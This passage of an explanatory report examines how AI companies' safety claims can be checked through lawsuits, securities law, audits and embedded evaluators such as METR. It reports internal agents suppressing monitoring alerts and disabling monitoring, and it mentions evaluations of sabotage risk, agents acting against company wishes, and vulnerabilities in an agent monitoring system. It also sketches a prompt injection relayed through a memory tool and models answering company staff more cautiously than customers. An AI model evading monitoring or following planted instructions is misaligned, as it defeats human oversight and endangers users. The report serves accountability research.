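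If OpenAI took those steps, they are evidence about its practices after July, but they don't rebut the allegation that its earlier assurances were misleading. The state uses some of OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone notes that Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI said it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Companies may conclude that candour is risky, although hiding the same problem could bring a worse lawsuit if it came out later.

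The court had made no findings by early December. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, and the judge can rule on what OpenAI may withhold. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, for example, led to a three-week trial that made public emails, text messages and the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes the court fight over whether Sam Altman or Musk could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims.

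Sworn testimony is more reliable than an interview, because lying can be a crime and the other side can challenge the witness with documents. But witnesses answer only what the lawyers ask. Musk's central claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity", and a trial about that might not cover claims about training methods.

### Eight states and child safety

A month before California sued, eight other states filed separate consumer protection suits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from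 telling their parents.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that the version for teenagers has safeguards "designed to reduce exposure" to topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. A safeguard can reduce exposure without preventing every case, so a harmful conversation doesn't prove the claim false. The states would learn more by comparing results for the same model with and without the safeguards. OpenAI may have to produce those results if the suits continue.

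The suits may also end before anyone establishes the facts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle a trial over teenage social media addiction. Such a settlement can change a company's practices without a court ruling on whether its earlier statements were true.

### What companies tell investors

Companies have already faced cases under US securities law for claiming to use techniques they didn't use. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced its first settlements over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had said that it used machine learning on its clients' personal data to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never done this. Delphia had admitted as much to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. It paid $225,000, and another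 adviser, Global Predictions, paid $175,000 over claims that included being the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Neither firm admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

The SEC could prove Delphia's claim false because it had the power to examine the firm and because the claim was specific. Delphia said it had put client data into its model, and it had not. If a listed company falsely claimed to have trained a model on a library of attacks, that would also be a specific claim about what went into a model.

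Vague praise is harder to challenge than a statement of fact. Courts call it puffery when it is so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Anthropic's statement that a model "underwent rigorous post-training" is factual in saying that post-training took place, but "rigorous" is probably puffery unless the company says what it means by it. A vague word can still be misleading if the company uses it to answer a specific question.

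Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a sincere opinion can still mislead if it leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a company might write, "We believe our monitoring is adequate," after its security team reported that half of its training runs have no monitoring. The executives may sincerely believe the statement, but investors would assume they had received no such report.

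Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its safety statements have reached more investors, who have stronger legal rights. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or a misleading omission. They generally don't have to show that Anthropic knew about the error, but they must have lost money, so the claim is worth little while the shares trade above the offer price. For later statements, including a system card or blog post that investors rely on, shareholders usually have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Anti-fraud rules already covered Anthropic's sales of shares to private investors. As a listed company, it must also file regular reports certified by its chief executive and finance chief.

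Warnings about risk can also mislead. Courts have allowed suits to proceed against companies that warned a problem might happen when it already had. Anthropic's broad warning about risks to humanity is probably too general to mislead in this way. But if the company told investors that its safeguards "could" fail during training when it already knew of an important failure, that warning might be misleading.

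Shareholders still have to find out about the failure. In most federal securities suits, they can't demand the company's documents until a judge allows the case to go ahead, and to get that far they need specific facts suggesting that a statement was false. Their lawyers therefore often start by looking for former employees.

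## How an audit can check that a technique was used

If a company agrees, an auditor can read its records without a lawsuit and earlier than courts and regulators, who usually ask for them after something has gone wrong. Accountants have long examined confidential records and told the public something useful about them, and much of the vocabulary in proposals for auditing AI companies comes from accounting.

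### Assurance and how much of it

In an attestation engagement, an independent practitioner reports on whether a company's assertion meets stated criteria. If the company asserts "we adversarially trained this model", the criteria define what counts as adversarial training.

CAMICO, an insurer of accounting firms, lists three types of attestation engagement: examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures. An examination gives reasonable assurance, or high but not complete confidence. A review gives only limited assurance, based on less evidence. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified checks, such as counting the attacks in a training data set, and reports the results. GAO's *Chapter 7*, part of the US government's auditing standards, explains that this last type includes no opinion or conclusion.

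According to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion that the company's assertion is reasonably stated. A practitioner giving limited assurance writes only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to readers. That wording doesn't show whether the practitioner read one memo or 500 training logs, so ICAEW tells practitioners to describe their work in plain English.

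ICAEW also warns that claims outside finance can be harder to check. A company's accounts record a sale twice, once as income and once as money received or owed, so an auditor can test one entry against the other. A carbon footprint may exist only in one employee's spreadsheet. An AI company's training records probably fall between these two cases, because software produces many of them automatically but nobody designed them to be checked against each other.

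A company representation is a formal statement by company staff that an auditor accepts without checking directly. For example, the head of post-training might sign a letter stating that a list of training runs is complete. An older US standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies, treats such letters as evidence but "not a substitute" for the auditor's own work. A letter prevents some misunderstandings, but an honest signer can still be mistaken.

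### A good design and a year of use

A control is a step that a company builds into its work to prevent or catch mistakes. At an AI company, a control might block the launch of any model until the training software confirms that the model has trained on the latest attacks. An auditor can check whether this control would work if people followed it, and whether they followed it all year.

Cloud companies commission SOC 2 reports to reassure customers about security and privacy. A Type 1 report covers only whether the controls are suitably designed and in place, according to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, a guide by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a longer period, which the auditor checks by testing samples from across that period. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the example of picking some former employees and checking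 that the company cut off their access.

Suppose the launch control is working on 1 March, but a manager switches it off for an October launch to meet a deadline. A Type 1 report dated 1 March would be accurate but would not reveal this. A Type 2 auditor covering the whole year might find the October launch, and would certainly examine it if there were few enough launches for the auditor to check them all.

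An AI company's existing SOC 2 report is unlikely to show whether the company used a safety technique it named. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the subjects of a SOC 2 report as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company can share the report only with customers, regulators and others who know the system well enough to understand it. But the Type 2 format would suit an audit of a technique claim, because the auditor has to describe each test and its result.

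### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assesses risks and responds to problems. Certifiers assess the management system, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains. They audit it in two stages and then return periodically, according to *ISO 42001 explained* by the certifier DQS.

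ERM CVS, another certifier, says in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* that a certificate gives assurance that the management system is in place at the time of the audit, but doesn't guarantee "specific AI performance outcomes". BSI, a standards body that also certifies companies, says that ISO 42001 doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation.

A reader who sees an ISO 42001 certificate should ask for its scope, which defines the AI systems it covers, and for the Statement of Applicability. In that statement, the company selects from the standard's 38 listed controls, according to *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, a guide by the software vendor CyberSaint. A company could hold a valid certificate without ever having adversarially trained a model. The certificate may still make an audit easier, because a certified company should have written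 down its risk assessments and who made which decisions.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The level measures how much confidence an audit gives, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

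| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents; the company's statements about training | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training logs and data, records of computing use, and interviews across several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
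| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, their weights and training data; authority to examine any decision | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records across the company's computers, and inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The access at each level largely determines what an auditor could conclude about a claim about adversarial training, though the researchers don't discuss such claims.

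An AAL-1 auditor could write, "We found nothing that contradicts the company's statement that it adversarially trained this model." The company might provide versions of the model saved before and after the training, and the auditor might find that attacks succeeded 40% of the time against the earlier version and 15% against the later one. The later version would be more resistant, but the auditor would largely be relying on the company's word that adversarial training was the reason. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call work at this level an audit.

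An AAL-2 auditor could conclude from sampled logs and data that the company trained the model on successful attacks. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor examines direct evidence of the training. It works well for detecting carelessness, such as a team that stopped following its own procedure, but less well for detecting fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't hiding training runs.

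At AAL-3, auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They could therefore conclude that the company adversarially trained this model and every release since, as a level 5 claim requires. Someone could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring tools or organising a conspiracy among several parties.

AAL-4 auditors plan for a company that will cheat whenever it can. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and reward staff who report hidden computing. They would also need proofs of training, a technology still in development. If all this worked, they could determine whether the company had used adversarial training, even if its executives had tried to fake it.

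AAL-2 is probably enough for most claims about adversarial training. So many developers use some form of it that a company has little reason to make up the claim entirely. It is more likely that the company stretched the term, trained only some of its models this way, or stopped doing it, and auditors can detect all three from training records. Higher levels make more sense when a company would gain a lot by lying or when a false claim could do great harm.

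### The audit, step by step

The steps below apply methods mostly from AAL-2 to an imaginary model, M2, which replaced an older model called M1.

The auditor and the company first agree in writing on what would make the claim true. They have to write their own criteria because, according to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has produced sufficiently detailed criteria that the industry accepts. The criteria might be that the company trained M2 on at least 10,000 attacks that had succeeded against M1 or an earlier version of M2, and that customers use the resulting weights. The figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, but without a minimum, 50 attacks would be enough. The auditor needs the final say on the criteria, since the company could otherwise choose ones it was certain to meet. Setting them before seeing any results also stops the auditor from relaxing them later.

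Next, the company lists every training run in the period, including failed and abandoned ones. For each run it gives the dates, the starting weights and the amount of computing used. The auditor compares this list with records made for another purpose, such as the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips.

The auditor then traces the released weights to a run. Software can reduce a file of weights to a short code, called a hash, that in practice changes if even one number in the file changes. If the hash of the file on the company's servers matches the hash saved at the end of run 412, that run produced M2. Run 412 started from weights saved by an earlier run, and the auditor follows this chain back to pretraining. Companies often compress weights before release, which changes the hash, so the auditor may have to repeat the compression before comparing hashes.

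The adversarial training has to be on this chain. The company may have adversarially trained a version of M2 in run 398, then released a faster version that didn't descend from it. Its researchers could believe that they had adversarially trained M2, although no customer used the version they trained. That would be level 3, a technique tried on a product model, not level 4.

Training software often mixes several data sets in chosen proportions, and the settings can list a set of attacks but give it a proportion of zero, so that it is never used in training. The auditor therefore needs the settings from run 412 itself, not a standard template. The auditor can also pick 200 attacks from the data at random and try them on M1. If 150 succeed, most of the data probably meets the criteria. If only ten do, the data may consist mainly of ordinary harmful requests that M1 already refused. To protect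 its secrets, the company may require the auditor to do this work on its premises or on a monitored laptop.

The settings record only what was planned, so the auditor also samples the logs to see what happened. A run planned for 20,000 steps may have crashed after 3,000, before the software reached most of the attacks. Checking the logs at random points throughout run 412 would probably reveal this.

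The auditor then tries to reproduce one of the company's results. If the company reported that attack success fell from 40% to 15%, the auditor runs the same attacks on the versions saved before and after the adversarial training, then tries new attacks that the company hasn't seen. If only the old attacks became less successful, the model may have learned to recognise just those attacks. The claim about training would still be true, but customers would want to know that the new attacks worked as well as before. With enough computing power, the auditor could also repeat part of the training with and without the attacks.

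Interviews can uncover things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might mention a late round of training to make M2 more polite, which is missing from the company's list and may have weakened the model's resistance to attack. The auditor should interview people separately and check their answers against the logs. Interviews alone are not enough, particularly if the company may be lying. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* reports that inspectors have criticised financial auditors who responded to a risk of fraud only by asking questions.

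The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the audited model. Unlike an outsider, the auditor has a trusted copy of the model and can compare its answers to many prompts with the public service's answers. Using ordinary customer accounts for this would prevent the company from giving the auditor special treatment. Brundage and colleagues think such comparisons may detect changed weights, but they have found little research on detecting other changes, such as a new system prompt or filter.

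Finally, the auditor reports the criteria, the assurance level, the conclusion and the reasons for it, and anything left out of the audit. The company can correct factual errors in a draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. A conclusion at AAL-2 might read, "In our opinion, the company trained M2 on more than 10,000 attacks that had succeeded against M1, and customers were using M2 on 3 March." The public may see only a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

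### How many runs to check

A company might make the broader claim that all its post-training runs include adversarial training. If it has thousands of runs, the auditor can check a random sample. When a share p of the runs lacks the technique, the chance that n randomly chosen runs all look clean is approximately

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of the runs on the list lacked the technique, a random sample of 59 would include none of them about 4.8% of the time, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> ≈ 0.048. With 58 runs, the chance would be just over 5%. An auditor who checks 59 random runs and finds the technique in all of them can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the runs on the list lack it.

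The table gives the number of clean runs an auditor needs for other standards.

| Share of runs to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% or more | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% or more | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Government auditors use similar figures. In its audit guide, the US housing department's watchdog asks for confidence of 90, 95 or 99% and a tolerable exception rate of 5 to 10% (HUD OIG, 2011). The most lenient combination, 90% confidence and a 10% exception rate, would require only 22 clean runs. That may be reasonable for housing paperwork, but one training run can produce a model that millions of people use. An AI auditor should therefore check every run that led to a released model and randomly sample the rest.

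One failure disproves a claim about "all" runs, but a sample with no failures can't prove it. Even when a sample contains a failure, the overall failure rate may still be low. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces figures from an American accountants' guide, gives an upper limit on that rate of 2.0% for 150 items with no failures and 3.2% for 150 items with one.

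The auditor must choose the sample, and every run on the list needs a chance of being picked. Under a standard from the AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, an auditor who can't test a sampled item in any suitable way must count it as a failure. Without this rule, a company could improve its result by deleting the logs of its worst runs.

The arithmetic covers only the risk that a sample is unrepresentative by chance. As the PCAOB's *AS 2315* explains, evaluating a sample doesn't address how the auditor treats the items in it. If a data set labelled "attacks" contains only ordinary requests and the auditor trusts the label, a bigger sample won't correct the mistake.

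### Runs missing from the list

Suppose a company carried out 1,000 runs, 50 of them without adversarial training, and its list leaves out exactly those 50. All 950 listed runs used the technique, so the chance that a random sample of 59 shows no missing adversarial training is 100%, not 4.8%. Even checking all 950 wouldn't reveal the omitted runs. The omission could be unintentional, since one team may have kept its records on a separate system.

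Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. An auditor can reduce it by starting with the models on sale, files of saved weights and bills from cloud providers, and checking that each one can be traced to a run on the list. Rewards for whistleblowers can also help, because at least one person usually knows about a hidden run.

Compute accounting means tracking how a company used its computing power, to verify what it says about its runs and limit how much it could have hidden. The auditor subtracts all recorded uses from the total available:

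$$U=C-\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i$$

Here C is the computing the company had available, c_i is the amount recorded for use i, N is the number of recorded uses, and U is the amount left unexplained. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records of training, research, serving customers and idle time add up to 7 million, 200,000 are unexplained. That gap is too small for a pretraining run of two million chip-hours, but large enough for 20 post-training runs of 10,000 chip-hours each.

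Compute accounting is better at ruling out a secret large model than at ruling out a brief round of further training on an existing one. The brief round may matter more for a claim about adversarial training, because it could weaken the model's resistance to attacks after the training that the company describes.

The calculation can also go wrong if the company rents chips that the auditor doesn't know about, or records a training run as customer use. Purchase records and cloud bills can help the auditor find rented chips, and being able to inspect individual jobs can help them find mislabeled training runs. A large gap may be due to poor records rather than deception. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult and expect auditors at the lower levels to take much of it on trust.

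### When an accurate audit misleads

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead readers about a company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified version of something as the whole. They describe four ways it can happen, all of which could affect an audit of M2.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. The auditor might confirm that the company adversarially trained M2. But a bank might be using a custom version that the company built from older weights without this training, so readers shouldn't assume that the finding about M2 covers all the company's products.

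Configuration drift happens when a company changes the system around a model after the audit. For example, M2 might be able to read a user's email in March but not send any, and in April the company might let it send messages without asking. The claim about training would still be true because the weights wouldn't have changed, but an attack that could only confuse the model in March could now make it send private information to a stranger. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change.

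Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, which the researchers call non-compositional safety and security. M2 might reliably ignore instructions planted in web pages, and a separate memory tool might accurately save summaries of pages the user has visited. But if a summary includes a planted instruction, M2 could later treat it as a note from the user and follow it. Testing the model and the memory tool separately could miss this.

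The fourth error, boundary mismatch, occurs when an auditor examines a well-protected part of a company while something more valuable is exposed elsewhere. The company might require passwords, limit requests and watch for abuse on its public service, but leave a copy of M2's weights on a poorly protected research server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to undo the adversarial training.

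## Who audits AI companies now, and how independent they are

By early December 2026, outside evaluators were working inside some AI companies. But apparently none had published an audit like the imaginary one of M2, in which the auditor traces a released model back to the training that the company says it used. In most existing reviews, evaluators test how models behave or judge a company's argument that its risks are low.

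### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but House Speaker Mike Johnson said its commitments were voluntary, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

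The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. The table follows the summary in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.

| By the end of | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
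| December 2026 | Take on an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

As Stan points out, no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could apparently meet the deadline for hiring an external auditor either by having a firm certify its management system under ISO/IEC 42001, without letting anyone look at a training run, or by commissioning a million-dollar audit with access to its training logs.

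The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because an auditor who starts on 31 December may have to wait a month for the company's minimum standards or agree on other criteria in the meantime. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline does not necessarily break the law.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the deal has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain customers if companies had to use accredited auditors. That is a reason to read the article with some care, but the question is a good one.

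### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six people on site and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. When Dario Amodei proposed the arrangement in September, he reserved the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that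 was merely unfavourable. These terms appear in Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The term "proprietary" could cover a lot of information. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of what it can't share publicly because of its commercial value, but an auditor would need that same information to check a claim about training. METR's team might see the records that settle such a claim but be able to publish only its conclusion.

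METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers roughly where the gaps are. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and no outside expert can now check.

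Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. METR had deeper access in October, so it had more to report and Anthropic had more to remove. The amount of redaction is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

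Auditors can still learn a lot about a company's public documents by reading its private ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

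Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but hid how close that estimate was to the threshold. The statement was about research speed, not a safety technique, but an auditor could compare a system card with training records in the same way.

### What the other reviews checked

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year. The first report, from 2025, covered sabotage, the risk that a model would secretly work against the company or its users. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave it an unredacted internal critique of the report, sample data from alignment tests of its models, and internal evidence about a capability threshold.

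METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", which was meant to confirm assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. The answers were Anthropic's own claims, but they put the company on record, and a false answer would have been harder to excuse than a vague blog post. METR couldn't publish the answers at the time, so readers couldn't see exactly what Anthropic had claimed.

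Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and other materials with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. It published reviews of two versions of the report and explained how the reviews differed, which gives readers some idea of what changed.

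Another review shows how thin a company's evidence can be. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk from its models automating research and development, because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members, as METR (2026) pointed out.

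METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss work relates more closely to training. Before releasing the gpt-oss models in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version to be more dangerous to estimate what a malicious user could do with the weights. METR made recommendations about these experiments and, in October 2025, published an account of how OpenAI followed up. However, this training was part of a risk test, not a technique for making the released models safer.

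For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR says it had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its earlier outside evaluations.

In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

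The table places these reviews on the AI Assurance Level scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues and described in the previous section. The levels are approximate because they are based only on public information about each review's access and duration.

| Review | Approximate level | What the evaluators examined | Did they check a technique claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | AAL-1 at most | The method of a risk experiment | No |
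| Anthropic's sabotage reports, 2025 and 2026 | AAL-1 | The company's argument that risk was low | At most indirectly, through the company's assurances |
| Internal agents at four companies, 2026 | AAL-1, perhaps higher in places | Whether agents could act against the company's wishes | No |
| OpenAI's monitoring, October 2026 | AAL-1, judging by its three-week length | How well a safeguard worked | Yes, for monitoring |
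| Research speed at Anthropic, October 2026 | Close to AAL-2 | How much AI speeds up research | No |

METR's continuing access at Anthropic might support work at AAL-2, since people who can use a company's internal tools can probably look at training logs and interview engineers. METR would still have to choose a claim about a safety technique and test it.

The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She points out that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly show to be true or false, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on alignment tests. This is a strong objection to an audit that certifies a model as safe. It is a weaker objection to an audit of whether a company trained a model on 10,000 successful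 attacks, because that is mostly a question about records. Evaluators have so far put most of their effort into the harder question of whether models are safe.

### What companies do with the findings

An evaluation may have little effect if the company ignores it. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on advanced models between March 2023 and August 2026.

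The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that pointed to what might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and say explicitly that the finding prompted it.

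That last condition is strict. If a university team publishes a way to get past a model's refusals, and the company trains its next model on the attack without mentioning the team, the study records no response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems with no recorded response, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings instead of 14%. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to respond, provided that the responses they published were real. The study, like the disclosure indexes, had to rely on the companies' word for that.

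The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, based on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A rule requiring companies to answer each serious finding within, say, 60 days would also make the study much easier to repeat, because a company's silence would no longer be ambiguous.

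### Money and access

The standard worry about auditors is that their clients pay them. The best-known example is Enron, an American energy company that in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen would have risked both sources of income by objecting to Enron's accounts. It approved accounts that concealed much of the company's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

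METR, a non-profit that raises money from donors, reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably keep operating if any one company stopped cooperating. A donor could still create a conflict of interest by owning a large stake in the company under review. Independence is harder for a commercial evaluator. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it named Accenture as an evaluator after the two companies announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough that Anthropic may be a small part of its business, but a reader would still want to know how much the partnership is worth to the people doing the evaluation.

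Even an evaluator who takes no money from a company needs its permission for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions. Gyges also argues that the proposal looks like an attempt to evade oversight. Establishing that would take evidence of Anthropic's motives, but METR's legal position is weak whatever the motives were.

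Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because someone with a million documents can get as little done as someone with none. Those people also have to feel free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, reportedly over communications with METR, may make staff elsewhere more careful about what they tell evaluators.

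Krywko reports that researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce varied the user's identity but kept the tasks the same. Models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, though the effects were small on average. An evaluator who uses an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would, which is a good reason to repeat some tests from an ordinary account.

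### Friends, colleagues and too few people

METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it was working from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges quotes this disclosure and credits METR for its candour, but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules. Under those rules, an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

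Putting evaluators in the company's offices could strengthen such ties. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen, which audited Enron, also had staff with offices in Enron's building, and Enron hired a number of them.

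Still, fixing one of Chiodo's two complaints makes the other worse, because auditors who talk to engineers every day can't remain strangers to them. Rotating the team every year or so would help, as would barring auditors from taking a job at the company soon after evaluating it. Both remedies are hard to carry out because so few people can do the work.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, since nobody else can properly audit that role. Six people can't do this at a company with thousands of employees. For instance, if none of the six knows how the company's software mixes training data, they might miss that someone set the proportion of attacks in the mix to zero. Gyges likewise considers METR too small for the job. Anthropic's use of several evaluators should help a little, but under the accord, six companies could soon be looking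 for auditors at once.

METR staff have publicly tried to dispel the idea that METR officially oversees the leading companies and would warn everyone about anything alarming. They have also argued that companies' willingness to share information limits evaluations more than METR's capacity does. According to the EconoTimes article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Redactions make repetition difficult because another team can't rerun an analysis without seeing the evidence.

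### Who should oversee the auditors

After the Enron scandal, the United States stopped relying on accountants to oversee one another. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The act also barred those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required lead audit partners to rotate. A similar body for AI could examine a sample of each auditor's files every year, including material that a company had redacted from the public report, and judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusion.

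Bodies that oversee auditors can fail too. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably didn't exist. For years its auditor, EY, had accepted a trustee's documents as evidence of money in Asian bank accounts without getting direct confirmation from the bank. Germany already had a public body to oversee auditors, and its head lost his job after it emerged that he had traded Wirecard shares while the body was looking into EY's work.

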